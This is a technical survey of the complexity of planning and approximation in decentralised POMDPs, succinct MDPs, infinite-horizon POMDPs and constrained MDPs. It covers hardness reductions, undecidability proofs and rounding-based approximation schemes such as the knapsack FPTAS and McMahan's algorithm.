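### Several agents with separate observations

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has two or more agents that share a reward. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses its action using only its own observation history. Bernstein and colleagues call the model a Dec-MDP if the agents' observations together always determine the state.

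Splitting observations between agents can make a problem hard even when it would be trivial for one planner with all the observations. Suppose a process shows agent 1 a random clause of a Boolean formula, and agent 1 names a variable in it. Agent 2 sees only this variable and gives it a value, and the team wins if the value satisfies the clause. Agent 2's policy is an assignment, so the team's best probability of winning is the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies. For the formula with all eight three-literal clauses over three variables, this is 7/8, while a single planner who sees the clause and the variable always wins.

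*Team Belief DAG* (2022) reduces 3SAT to a game with a team of two players and no opponent, and uses the PCP theorem to show that the game's value is NP-hard to approximate. Chaining also strengthens such results. If the agents in the example play 64 rounds and earn a reward only if they win all of them, their best chance of success falls from 0.875 to about 0.0002. Remembering earlier rounds does not help them, because each round uses a newly drawn clause.

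Approximation can be hard even with two agents that each act only once. In Witsenhausen's problem, agent 1 sees a number and may shift it at a cost, and agent 2 tries to cancel the shifted number after seeing only a noisy version of it. Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, proved that when the initial number has n possible values, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(2−δ) of the lowest cost, for any δ > 0.

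Over longer horizons, Dec-POMDPs are harder still. Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether a joint policy can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for two agents, even in a Dec-MDP, if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. In NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Here the proof is the joint policy, which lists an action for each of exponentially many observation histories. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time reduction can turn Dec-POMDPs into ordinary POMDPs unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all equal.

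The NEXP-hardness proof uses a tiling problem, which is to decide whether a huge square board can be covered with given types of tile so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. The process gives each agent the address of a random cell, bit by bit, and each agent names a tile for its cell. If the two cells are the same or adjacent, the tiles must fit. The process has too few states to store the full addresses, so it stores one bit of each, and the agents later have to repeat their addresses in full. They receive a penalty if they get a stored bit wrong. The stored variable in the SSAT process works the same way.

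The agents can avoid a negative expected reward only if a consistent tiling exists. This settles the complexity of the exact problem but not of approximation, because a tiling with a single clash earns almost the same expected reward as a perfect one. On a board with 2²⁰ cells along each side, the process picks the two clashing cells with probability less than 10⁻²³.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, extended the hardness result to approximation by modelling the agents as provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol, where a randomised polynomial-time verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate with one another. MIP, the class of problems with such protocols, equals NEXP. For an input of length n, the provers can convince the verifier with probability greater than 1 − 2^(−n) if the answer is "yes", but with probability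 less than 2^(−n) if it is "no", whatever they reply.

In the planning problem, the provers become the agents, the verifier's questions become their observations and their replies become actions. The verifier's coin tosses become random transitions, and its acceptance earns a reward of 1. The value is then close to either 1 or 0, so an ε-approximation for any fixed ε below 1 would distinguish the two cases. In a flat representation, the process again has too few states to store a whole conversation, so a reduction must also check long messages piece by piece, as in the tiling proof. Rabinovich and colleagues conclude that approximation does not lower the complexity. Since P ≠ NEXP, this rules out a polynomial-time ε-approximation for Dec-POMDPs without any unproven assumption, whereas the results for a single planner depend on P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE.

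In *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, Lee and Jiang (2019) define a version of stochastic satisfiability for several agents, in which each ∃ variable may depend only on a specified set of random variables instead of on all earlier ones. They prove the problem NEXP-complete and reduce Dec-POMDPs to it. For example, suppose two coins set y₁ and y₂, x₁ may depend only on y₁, and x₂ only on y₂. The formula is true if x₁ and x₂ differ exactly when y₁ and y₂ are both true. A player who sees both coins can always make the formula true. If two players see one coin each, the best they can do is make it true in three of the four cases, which they achieve by always setting x₁ and x₂ to true.

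Restricting the model sometimes lowers the complexity. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the Dec-MDP problem remains NEXP-complete if the only restriction is that the agents aim for a goal state. The problem becomes easier if the agents' observations together determine the state and neither agent's actions affect the other's transitions or observations. Each agent then needs only its latest observation instead of its whole history, so a joint policy is short and the problem is in NP.

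*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) examines whether it helps to let agents share information at a cost. Free and complete sharing would turn the problem into an ordinary POMDP, which is still PSPACE-hard, so the paper also assumes that the agents' combined observations are informative about the state. Even then, getting within ε/H of the optimum over H steps is PSPACE-hard if an agent can be affected by another's action without knowing what the other knew when it acted. High communication costs can prevent the agents from sharing this missing information.

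This hardness result concerns an error that shrinks as the horizon grows. For ε = 0.1 and H = 100, the permitted error is 0.001, while the total reward can reach 100. The result therefore does not replace the NEXP-hardness of approximation within a fixed relative error, which applies to agents without such help. Liu and colleagues give planning algorithms for some sharing patterns that run in only slightly more than polynomial time when each agent does know what the agents influencing it knew and several further conditions hold.

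## Succinct descriptions and infinite horizons

For a single planner, the hardness results so far depend on assuming P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE. Two changes to the model remove the need for these assumptions. With a succinct description, even fully observable MDPs can be too hard to approximate in polynomial time. With an infinite horizon, some POMDPs cannot be approximated by any algorithm.

### Evaluating a circuit by planning

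Lusena and colleagues start from the circuit value problem, which asks whether a given Boolean circuit outputs 1 on a given input. This problem is P-complete. They turn the circuit into an MDP whose states are the gates. The process starts at the output gate and moves backwards along the wires until it reaches an input gate:

- At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the two predecessors to visit, because one true input is enough.
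- At an AND gate, a fair coin chooses, because both inputs have to be true.
- An input gate with value 1 earns a reward R, and one with value 0 earns nothing.

If the circuit outputs 1, the planner can choose a true predecessor at every OR gate and is certain to earn R. If it outputs 0, then under every policy some sequence of coin tosses leads to a 0.

NOT gates require an extra bit in the state to record whether the process has passed an odd number of them. If it has, the planner must show that a gate is false. An OR gate is false only if both its inputs are, so AND and OR gates swap roles, as do the input values 0 and 1.

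For the circuit (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) with a = 1 and b = 0, the coin picks one of the two brackets. In the first, the planner chooses a and earns R. In the second, choosing ¬a earns nothing, so the planner earns R only if c = 1. The value is therefore R if c = 1 and R/2 if c = 0.

In a circuit C with |C| gates, the chance of ending at a 0 may be as small as 2^(−|C|), so Lusena and colleagues set R = 2^(|C|+k+1). The value is R if the circuit outputs 1 and at most R − 2^(k+1) if it outputs 0. A k-additive approximation returns at least R − k in the first case and less than that in the second, so it solves the circuit value problem. Therefore, k-additive approximation is P-hard for MDPs (their Theorem 5.1).

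Like the P-completeness of exact planning, the theorem implies only that a large parallel speed-up is unlikely. The problem is still tractable, since dynamic programming solves it exactly in polynomial time.

### Circuits too large to write out

In the succinct circuit value problem, the input is a small circuit S that describes a large circuit C. Given the number of a gate in C, S computes the numbers and types of its neighbours. With 40-bit gate numbers, C can have about a trillion gates. The problem is EXP-complete.

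Lusena and colleagues describe the corresponding MDP with a two-phase temporal Bayes net (2TBN), the representation by fluents introduced earlier. It contains two copies of every fluent, one for the current time step and one for the next. A directed graph without cycles links each new value to the values that influence it, which may include both current values and other new values. For a delivery robot, the new value of "package delivered" might depend on the current value of "package on board" and the new value of "at the door".

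The state of the MDP consists of a gate number, the gate's type, the bit for NOT gates, and a random bit that serves as the coin. With 40-bit gate numbers, this takes 43 fluents, plus one for each gate of S. The wires of S become dependencies between new values, so the net evaluates all of S in one time step and the process moves to the next gate of C.

Theorem 5.2 shows that k-additive approximation is EXP-hard for MDPs in this form. Theorem 5.3 extends the result to MDPs described by circuits that compute single bits of the transition probabilities and rewards. So neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

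### Hardness with small rewards

The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses enormous rewards because C may have exponentially many gates. Lusena and colleagues set R to 2^(2^(|S|+k+1)), which has more than 8 × 10³¹ binary digits when |S| = 100 and k = 5. The input stays short because it contains only a circuit that computes any one digit of R.

No polynomial-time algorithm can print a number of that length. Even if an MDP had only one action, with reward R, writing down its value to within k would take exponential time, so the theorem holds partly for a trivial reason. It would be more informative to know whether approximation is still hard when the rewards are small.

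Additive approximation is hard for average reward. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves a different hardness result by restarting a process repeatedly, and the same method works for circuits. Every step earns 1 until the process reaches an input gate that would have earned nothing, after which every step earns 0. At any other input gate, the process returns to the output gate. If C outputs 1, the planner can continue forever with an average reward of 1. If C outputs 0, each pass reaches a gate that ends the rewards with probability at least p, for some p > 0. The chance of avoiding such gates for n passes is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 however small p is, so the average reward is 0.

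It is therefore EXP-hard to approximate the average-reward value of a succinct MDP within any fixed additive error below 1/2, or within any relative error ε below 1. The original construction does not give the relative-error result, because a false circuit may have a value only slightly below R.

This argument requires an infinite horizon. If p is 2^(−2¹⁰⁰), even 2¹⁰⁰ steps are far too few for a failure to become likely. For a horizon of polynomial length, the stochastic satisfiability game from the previous section gives a weaker result. A succinct MDP can store all n variables in n fluents, so it can evaluate the formula directly, without having to detect cheating, and give a reward of 1 if the formula is true. The instances from Shamir's proof then have a value close to 1 or close to 0, which makes approximation within a small fixed error PSPACE-hard.

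With a fixed discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, the difficulty is less severe, because a given error allows the algorithm to ignore rewards after a fixed number of steps. A randomised algorithm can try every action, sample some possible next states for each, and repeat this to the required depth. This takes polynomial time for a fixed error. However, with two actions, 100 samples per action and a depth of 66 steps, the algorithm would examine about 10¹⁵² states.

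A good policy written as a table with one action per state would be exponentially long, but a short program might still compute the right actions. As *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* points out, a problem can be hard, or even undecidable, and still have a very short solution. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) constructed succinct MDPs, with rewards that are linear functions of the fluents, for which no short description of a good policy exists under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The result covers even policies that are only a polynomially poor approximation of the optimum.

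### Encoding a Turing machine

In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that several infinite-horizon planning problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them on every input. They started from the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given Turing machine (a formal model of a computer program) ever stops. They constructed an unobservable POMDP whose value is close to 1 if the machine halts and close to 0 if it does not.

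Without observations, a policy is a sequence of actions. The planner uses the actions as letters to write out a complete run of the machine, from start to halt, over and over. The process has too few states to store the run, so it uses coin tosses to check it. Condon and Lipton devised this proof in 1989 for probabilistic finite automata, which are POMDPs without observations, as Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*. Rote (2024) works through the proof in detail in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*.

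The first step replaces the Turing machine with an equivalent machine that has two counters, which it can raise, lower or test for zero. The planner writes the counters as rows of symbols. For example, 0000 11 q means that the counters are 4 and 2 and the internal state is q. The process can easily check that the run starts and ends correctly and that the internal states follow the rules. It cannot directly check that each counter changes correctly from one step to the next, because the counters can be arbitrarily large.

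Suppose the process has to decide whether two rows have the same length, and their lengths are i and j. It rejects them as different if i and j leave different remainders on division by 12. Meanwhile, it tosses four coins:

- the red coin 2i times
- the orange coin 2j times
- the blue and green coins i + j times each

A coin is "lucky" if it lands heads every time. If red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, the result is "different". If blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is, the result is "same". In all other cases, which are the vast majority, the result is "undecided".

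If i = j, the process tosses all the coins equally often, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, red is lucky with probability 2⁻²⁰, and blue and green with probability 2⁻³² each, so "different" is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same". This lower bound holds for all unequal lengths with the same remainder, because they differ by at least 12. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, explains that a simple race between red and orange would not work because the first row could be too long on one occasion and too short on another.

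The process declares a run "correct" if all its comparisons give "same" and "incorrect" if they all give "different". The two verdicts are equally likely for a true run, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for a run with an error. The planner wins at the first "correct" verdict and loses after ten "incorrect" ones. Winning earns a reward of 1 at every later step, so the average reward equals the probability of winning.

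If the machine halts, the planner can repeat the machine's true run and lose with probability only 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001. If the machine never halts, every run the planner completes contains an error, and the planner wins with probability at most about 0.005. Verdicts are so rare that, by Rote's estimate, a run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, which is 8 × 10⁶⁰ for m = 10, but an infinite horizon allows any number.

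### Why no algorithm can approximate the average

An algorithm that could approximate the average-reward value with ε = 0.9 would output at least 0.099 if the machine halts and at most 0.005 if it doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem. For ε closer to 1, replacing the numbers 10 and 12 in the construction with larger ones brings the average-reward values in the two cases as close to 1 and 0 as necessary. This proves Theorem 6.3 of Lusena and colleagues, which states that no algorithm can ε-approximate the time-dependent average-reward value of unobservable POMDPs for any ε below 1. Corollary 6.4 extends this to POMDPs in general and to history-dependent policies.

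Rote notes that too few repetitions of a true run can give a probability that is near neither 0 nor 1. Lusena and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they say that exactly one policy in the construction has a performance near 1 and all others are near 0. The theorem still holds because it depends only on the best policy.

Fijalkow gives another proof, in which an unlimited horizon can turn the slightest advantage into near certainty. Suppose the planner can pass a certain test with probability x. Each round begins with a coin flip, and the planner then takes the test n times. On heads, it wins if it passes every time. On tails, it loses if it fails every time. Any other outcome leads to a new round. For x = 0.6 and n = 20, winning is (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,325, times as likely as losing, and the planner will almost certainly have won or lost within a million rounds. If x is at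 most 1/2, the planner wins with probability at most 1/2. No algorithm can decide whether some sequence of actions achieves x > 1/2, so none can distinguish a value of 1 from a value of at most 1/2.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that the greatest probability of ever reaching a goal cannot be approximated even within 1/3. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) report in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that planning for a goal is undecidable even without observations if the plan can be any length. These results do not depend on large rewards, since the total reward in such a problem is at most 1.

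An algorithm can still find lower bounds that converge to the average-reward value. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proved that for every ε > 0, some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the value. An algorithm can therefore evaluate all finite-memory policies one after another and keep the best one found so far. It will eventually come within ε, but no general rule can determine when to stop.

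Some restricted classes do allow such a rule:

- Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, show that approximation is decidable for a class of unobservable MDPs with certain ergodic properties, although the exact problem remains undecidable.
- Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues give an algorithm for approximating the probability of reaching a goal when the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state.
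- In the revealing POMDPs that Asadi and colleagues study, the planner has some chance of learning the exact state at every step. Approximating the average-reward value is then EXP-complete, and it is EXP-hard for every fixed error below 1/2. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even in a flat representation.

### Cutting off a discounted horizon

Madani and colleagues also proved that policy existence is undecidable for discounted rewards, but their approximation results cover only undiscounted ones. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as required by ignoring everything after a certain step.

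Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then, as in value iteration, the rewards after the first T steps add at most β^T R/(1 − β).

Let μ be the infinite-horizon value and μ_T the best discounted total over T steps. Following the best T-step policy and then acting arbitrarily earns at least μ_T, and no policy can earn more than μ_T plus the bound above. Therefore

μ_T ≤ μ ≤ μ_T + β^T R/(1 − β).

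For an error of at most ε, it is enough that

T ≥ ln(R/(ε(1 − β))) / ln(1/β).

For β = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the condition is 0.9^T ≤ 0.001, or T ≥ 65.6, so 66 steps are enough. The remaining rewards then add up to at most 0.0096. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 more steps, but the cutoff grows quickly as β approaches 1:

| Discount factor β | Steps for an error of 0.01 |
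|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

If the input gives β in binary, the cutoff can be exponential in the length of the input, as Balaji and colleagues point out for MDPs.

The truncated problem is an ordinary finite-horizon POMDP, which an algorithm can solve exactly but not necessarily quickly. With two actions and two observations, the search tree for 66 steps has 4⁶⁶ branches, about 5 × 10³⁹. For fixed β, R and ε, the tree's size is polynomial in the number of actions and observations, so this method is technically an additive scheme.

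In a fully observable MDP, the cutoff helps much more. Exact planning is EXP-hard when the input gives a finite horizon H in binary, but for discounted rewards, *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (Tseng, 1990) gives an approximation algorithm whose running time is proportional to log(1/ε), log H and 1/(1 − β). For example, with β = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, 66 rounds of value iteration bring the error within 0.01 even if the horizon is a million steps.

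The cutoff also explains how an exact question can be undecidable when approximation is possible. An algorithm can test whether the value exceeds a threshold K by approximating the value with smaller and smaller errors. If the value differs from K, the error eventually becomes small enough to determine which is larger, but if they are equal, the algorithm never stops.

When rewards are non-negative, truncation can also achieve any relative error. As shown earlier, a positive value is at least δ = (βν)^|S| · ζ, where ν is the smallest nonzero transition probability, |S| the number of states and ζ the smallest nonzero reward. An additive error of εδ is therefore a relative error of at most ε. With 20 states, β = 0.9, ν = 1/2 and rewards of 0 or 1, truncating after 196 steps keeps the relative error within 10%.

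Average reward is different because the first T steps have no effect on it, however large T is. As β approaches 1, (1 − β) times the discounted value converges to the average-reward value. An algorithm can compute each of these discounted values to any accuracy, but by Theorem 6.3 it cannot determine in general how close β must be to 1.

### Stationary policies

This undecidability does not affect stationary policies. In an unobservable POMDP, a stationary policy repeats a single action forever, so it cannot encode the run of a machine. More generally, a POMDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and an algorithm can evaluate each exactly by solving linear equations.

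Theorem 6.1 of Lusena and colleagues states that the stationary policy existence problem is NP-complete for both discounted and average reward. The proof reuses the finite-horizon reduction from 3SAT. With discounting, the reward for reaching the winning state stays positive because it arrives after at most 3m steps for a formula with m clauses. A single reward would not affect the long-run average, so for average reward the winning state gives a reward of 1 at every step. The value is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. By Theorem 6.2, the stationary value has an ε-approximation under either criterion if and only if P = NP.

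## Fully polynomial schemes from rounded dynamic programming

An FPTAS exists for many planning problems that are NP-hard only because of large numbers in the input. The usual construction starts from an exact dynamic program whose table has a column for every possible total reward. Rounding the rewards makes the table small, but one must then prove that the accumulated rounding error stays small.

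### The knapsack problem

The knapsack problem is a planning problem without randomness. The planner considers n items in turn and takes or skips each one. Item i has value vᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the chosen items together may weigh at most W. The state consists of the next item and the weight used so far, and the reward for taking an item is its value. Items heavier than W can never be taken, so we assume there are none.

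Let L(i, v) be the lowest weight at which some selection from the first i items has a total value of exactly v, or infinity if no selection does. Then L(0, 0) = 0, L(0, v) = ∞ for v > 0, and

L(i, v) = min [ L(i − 1, v), wᵢ + L(i − 1, v − vᵢ) ].

The planner skips item i in the first option and takes it in the second, which requires v ≥ vᵢ. The optimum is the largest v with L(n, v) ≤ W. If the most valuable item is worth vmax, the totals go up to n · vmax, so the program takes about n² · vmax steps, which is too many if vmax has 50 digits.

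The FPTAS measures values in units of

u = ε · vmax/n

and rounds each vᵢ down to ⌊vᵢ/u⌋ units. No item is then worth more than n/ε units, so the same dynamic program takes about n³/ε steps, however large the original values are.

Rounding lowers the value of each item by less than u, and the returned selection is the best one in rounded values. Therefore

value of the returned selection ≥ u · (its rounded total) ≥ u · (rounded total of the optimal selection) ≥ optimum − nu = optimum − ε · vmax.

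The most valuable item fits in the knapsack by itself, so the optimum is at least its value, vmax, and the result is at least (1 − ε) × optimum.

Suppose three items have values 61, 103 and 119 and weights 10, 20 and 30, the capacity is 50, and ε = 0.1. The unit is 0.1 × 119/3, or about 3.97, and the rounded values are 15, 25 and 30.

| Items | Rounded total | Weight | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
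| 1 | 15 | 10 | 61 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 103 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 119 |
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 30 | 164 |
| 1 and 3 | 45 | 40 | 180 |
| 2 and 3 | 55 | 50 | 222 |
| all | 70 | 60 | 283 |

All three items together are too heavy, so the scheme returns items 2 and 3. Their total value of 222 is optimal, although the scheme guarantees only 199.8. It finds the optimum for these items at every ε below 1, because the unit is then less than 40 and replacing either item 2 or item 3 with item 1 loses at least 42, so rounding cannot change which selection is best. The scheme can make mistakes when values are closer. With a unit of 3.97, for example, items worth 104 and 107 both round down to 26, and the scheme may pick the less valuable one.

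The exact table has columns for totals up to 283, and the rounded table for totals up to 70. If every value were a million times larger, the exact table would grow to 283 million columns, but the rounded one would stay the same size because the rounding unit would grow by the same factor.

A table with a column for every weight would also solve the problem exactly, but rounding the weights could produce a selection that is slightly too heavy. Rounding the values affects only how good the selection is.

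### When rounding is enough

The method works if large numbers are the only reason the exact table is large. The POMDPs built from 3SAT have only rewards of 0 and 1, so there is nothing to round, and their difficulty comes from states that look alike. The method also fails for the knapsack problem with limits on both weight and volume. One selection may be light and bulky and another heavy and compact, so storing only the lowest weight for each total value is no longer enough. As shown earlier, this version has no FPTAS unless P = NP.

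The rounding errors must also add up slowly. If each of T stages adds an error of at most δ, the total is at most Tδ, so δ only has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. The same is true of relative errors, because

(1 − δ)^T ≥ 1 − Tδ.

For example, an error of 0.1% per stage over 100 stages leaves at least 90% of the optimum. If each stage doubled the errors of earlier stages, 100 stages would multiply the first error by about 10³⁰, and the table would need an enormous number of columns to keep the final error small.

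Random transitions do not amplify errors in the state values. The expected future reward is a weighted average of the possible next states' values, so if each value is off by at most δ, the average is too.

### Planning within a budget

In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy must keep its cost within a budget B. A drone, for example, may have to survey as much ground as possible on one battery charge.

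If the budget limits only the expected cost, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard because the knapsack problem is a special case, where each item taken adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. In the example above, a randomised policy could always take items 1 and 2 and take item 3 with probability 2/3. Its expected value would be about 243, higher than that of the best deterministic policy, and its expected weight would be exactly 50, but its actual weight would be 60 two thirds of the time.

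Khonji (2023) notes in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* that the problem is hard even with a horizon of two steps. Suppose the process first moves at random to one of n states, each of which offers one item with its value and weight multiplied by n. The expected reward and cost of a policy are then the total value and weight of the items it would take. The planner has to divide one budget among all n states, even though it will visit only one of them.

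McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave an FPTAS for deterministic policies, which may depend on the whole history. Feinberg had proved in 2000 that the discounted version of the problem is NP-hard, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate it had been open since then. The scheme covers three kinds of constraint:

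- An expectation constraint limits the expected total cost.
- An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every run that can occur.
- An anytime constraint limits the running total at every step of every such run.

Almost-sure and anytime constraints differ if costs can be negative. Suppose a robot with a 10-unit battery uses 8 units, then 5, and then recharges 4. The final total of 9 satisfies an almost-sure constraint, but the running total reaches 13, which violates an anytime constraint because the battery would have run out before the recharge.

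Each of these costs follows a recursion in which the cost from a state onward is the cost of the chosen action plus a combination of the costs from the possible next states. The combination is their weighted average for an expectation constraint, their maximum for an almost-sure constraint, and the larger of that maximum and 0 for an anytime constraint. An algorithm can compute this combination one next state at a time. McMahan calls such criteria *time-space recursive*.

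A chance constraint, which limits the probability that total cost exceeds the budget, does not fit this pattern because the risk from a state onward depends on how much the planner has already spent. McMahan cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that finding any policy satisfying such a constraint is NP-hard.

### Dividing a demand among the next states

As in the knapsack table, McMahan's algorithm looks for the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. Let Cₕ(s, v) be the lowest cost from state s at step h onward if the policy must earn an expected reward of at least v from there. McMahan calls v a *value demand*. To meet it, the planner chooses an action a and assigns a new demand v(s′) to every possible next state s′ so that

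r(s, a) + Σ t(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≥ v.

Among all choices that satisfy this condition, the planner takes the one with the lowest cost. The policy stores the demand it assigned to the state it reaches and continues from there. The optimal value is the largest v for which C₁(s₀, v) is within the budget.

For example, suppose the demand is 10, an action earns 2, and the next state is A or B with probability 1/2 each. The demands on A and B must then average at least 8. The planner can require 8 in both states, or 16 in A and 0 in B if rewards are easier to obtain in A.

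An exact version of this algorithm runs into two difficulties. One is the number of possible demands. With two states, two actions and ten steps, McMahan's upper bound on the number of different policy values from a given state is 2¹⁰²³. Rounding the demands down to multiples of a small number δ solves this.

The other difficulty is the number of ways to divide a demand among the next states. With 100 demand levels and 20 possible next states, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, and finding the minimum-cost one is a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm therefore goes through the next states in order and records only the total expected reward assigned so far. Rounding this partial sum after every state keeps the number of cases small, as in the knapsack scheme.

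The algorithm thus rounds over both time and successor states. With S states, each step involves up to S roundings of partial sums and one rounding of the demands, so it adds an error of at most (S + 1)δ. Over H steps, including one more rounding of the initial demand, the total error is at most (H(S + 1) + 1)δ. Setting

δ = ε/(H(S + 1) + 1)

limits the loss to ε.

The algorithm never rounds costs, so the policy it returns does not exceed the budget. Lowering a demand never raises the cost of meeting it, so rounding demands down cannot make a feasible problem look infeasible.

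### Additive and relative guarantees

If rewards lie between −R and R and the levels are evenly spaced, the running time is of order

H⁷ · S⁵ · A · R³/ε³,

where A is the number of actions. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps, R = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ steps, or three days at a billion steps per second. Doubling the horizon multiplies the time by 128. McMahan leaves open whether a substantially faster scheme exists.

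The running time also grows with R, so this additive scheme is polynomial only if R is at most polynomial in the input length. Some limit on R is necessary because the knapsack problem has no k-additive approximation unless P = NP.

For larger rewards, McMahan spaces the levels geometrically, with each level 1/(1 − δ) times the one below. Rounding down then loses at most a fraction δ, and with the same choice of δ the policy earns at least (1 − ε) times the optimum. Suppose again 10 states and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1, positive rewards between 1 and 2⁵⁰, and nonzero transition probabilities of at least 1/2. About 114,000 geometric levels cover all positive values, and a reward of zero needs one more. An additive error of 0.1 would require about 10²⁰ evenly spaced levels.

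The relative scheme requires non-negative rewards. If large gains and losses can cancel, as in the earlier example, a small relative error in one term can become a large relative error in the sum.

### More than one budget

With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, as the knapsack problem again shows. Suppose taking an item uses its weight from the first budget and skipping it uses its value from the second. If the items are worth 283 in total and the second budget is 61, a policy can skip items worth at most 61, so it must take items worth at least 222.

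In the example, taking items 2 and 3 uses exactly 50 from the first budget and 61 from the second. If the second budget were 60, no policy would satisfy both constraints. In general, deciding whether a feasible policy exists is equivalent to deciding whether some selection within the weight limit reaches a given value, which is the NP-complete decision version of the knapsack problem. Allowing an approximation algorithm to return a policy with a lower reward does not make it easier to find a feasible one. McMahan suggests that special cases with several constraints may still have efficient approximations.

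### Policies that do not remember their demands

Khonji's earlier scheme also computes the lowest cost for each rounded reward, but its policies depend only on the current state and time. This makes planning harder when different paths lead to the same state. Suppose the planner needs an expected reward of 5 from state C after passing through A, but 9 after passing through B. McMahan's policy keeps track of the required reward and can act differently in the two cases, while Khonji's must take the same action in both if it reaches C at the same time.

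Khonji therefore assumes *local transitions*, meaning each state shares possible future states with at most a constant number of other states at the same time step. The algorithm plans jointly for each group of states that share a future. Its running time is polynomial only if the groups have bounded size, because the number of combinations of reward levels grows exponentially with group size. With 1,000 levels, a group of three states has 10⁹ combinations and a group of 20 has 10⁶⁰.

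The scheme also covers a limit on the total probability of failure when each state has its own chance of failure. Unlike with the chance constraint on total cost, the risk from a state onward does not depend on the cost already incurred. If r(s) is the chance of failure in state s, the risk from s onward is r(s) + (1 − r(s)) times the average risk from the next states.

Khonji's proof establishes an additive error of ε times the largest reward of any action, but its step from there to a relative error has a gap. That step assumes that the optimal value is at least as large as the largest reward. The justification is that no feasible policy can use an action whose reward exceeds the optimal value, so one can delete such actions. This is true without randomness, but in a random process a policy may reach the action only rarely. If the only reward is 1, in a state that the process reaches with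 probability 1/1,000, the optimal value is 0.001. With ε = 0.1 and two steps, the scheme rounds this value to 0 and may return a policy that earns nothing. McMahan points out that constrained MDPs, unlike the knapsack problem, have no easily computed lower bound on the optimum, and the geometric levels avoid the need for one.

### Choosing points from the function itself

The schemes for constrained MDPs list every state. This is impractical when the state is a number that can be very large, such as the stock in a warehouse that can hold a trillion units. Each month, the manager sees the stock, decides how much to order and then faces random demand. The lowest expected cost from month t onward when the stock is x, written zₜ(x), follows a recurrence like that of value iteration, but a table of zₜ would have a trillion entries.

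Halman and several co-authors developed a method for such problems based on *K-approximation sets*. For K ≥ 1, a function φ̃ is a K-approximation of a non-negative function φ if, for every x,

φ(x) ≤ φ̃(x) ≤ K · φ(x).

If φ is monotone, it is enough to store its values at points between which it changes by at most a factor of K.

Alon (2016), in *Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes (FPTAS) for Some Counting Problems*, illustrates this with the function φ(x) = x on the numbers from 1 to M. For K = 2, one stores M and the powers of 2 up to M, which takes 21 points if M is a million. To approximate φ(700), one looks up the next stored point, 1,024, which is less than twice 700.

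For an increasing function φ, the algorithm starts at the right end of the domain. It uses binary search to find the leftmost point where φ is at least 1/K of its value at the current point, stores that point, and continues from there. If φ jumps by more than a factor of K between two neighbouring points, the algorithm stores both. The number of stored points is about the base-K logarithm of the largest function value. The size of the domain affects only the time for each binary search, which grows with the logarithm of that size.

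These points depend on the function, whereas McMahan's geometric levels depend only on the range of possible rewards. The algorithm therefore stores very few points where the function is flat.

Dynamic programs mostly add functions, average them and take minima, and none of these operations makes the approximation worse. If φ̃ and ψ̃ are K-approximations of φ and ψ, then φ̃ + ψ̃ is a K-approximation of φ + ψ, and the smaller of φ̃ and ψ̃ is a K-approximation of the smaller of φ and ψ. The error grows only when the algorithm approximates a function that is already an approximation, which multiplies the two factors. Over T stages the factor is K^T, so the algorithm sets

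K = (1 + ε)^(1/T).

For 12 months and ε = 0.1, K is about 1.008. If costs range from 1 to a billion, about 2,600 points per month are enough.

Alon's worked example shows how errors can compound when K is large. The task is to count the ways to choose one number from each of the sets {1, 3, 7}, {2, 5} and {3, 9} so that they sum to at least 17. With K = 2 in each of three stages, the algorithm guarantees an answer within a factor of 8. It returns 12, the total number of possible choices, while the correct answer is 3.

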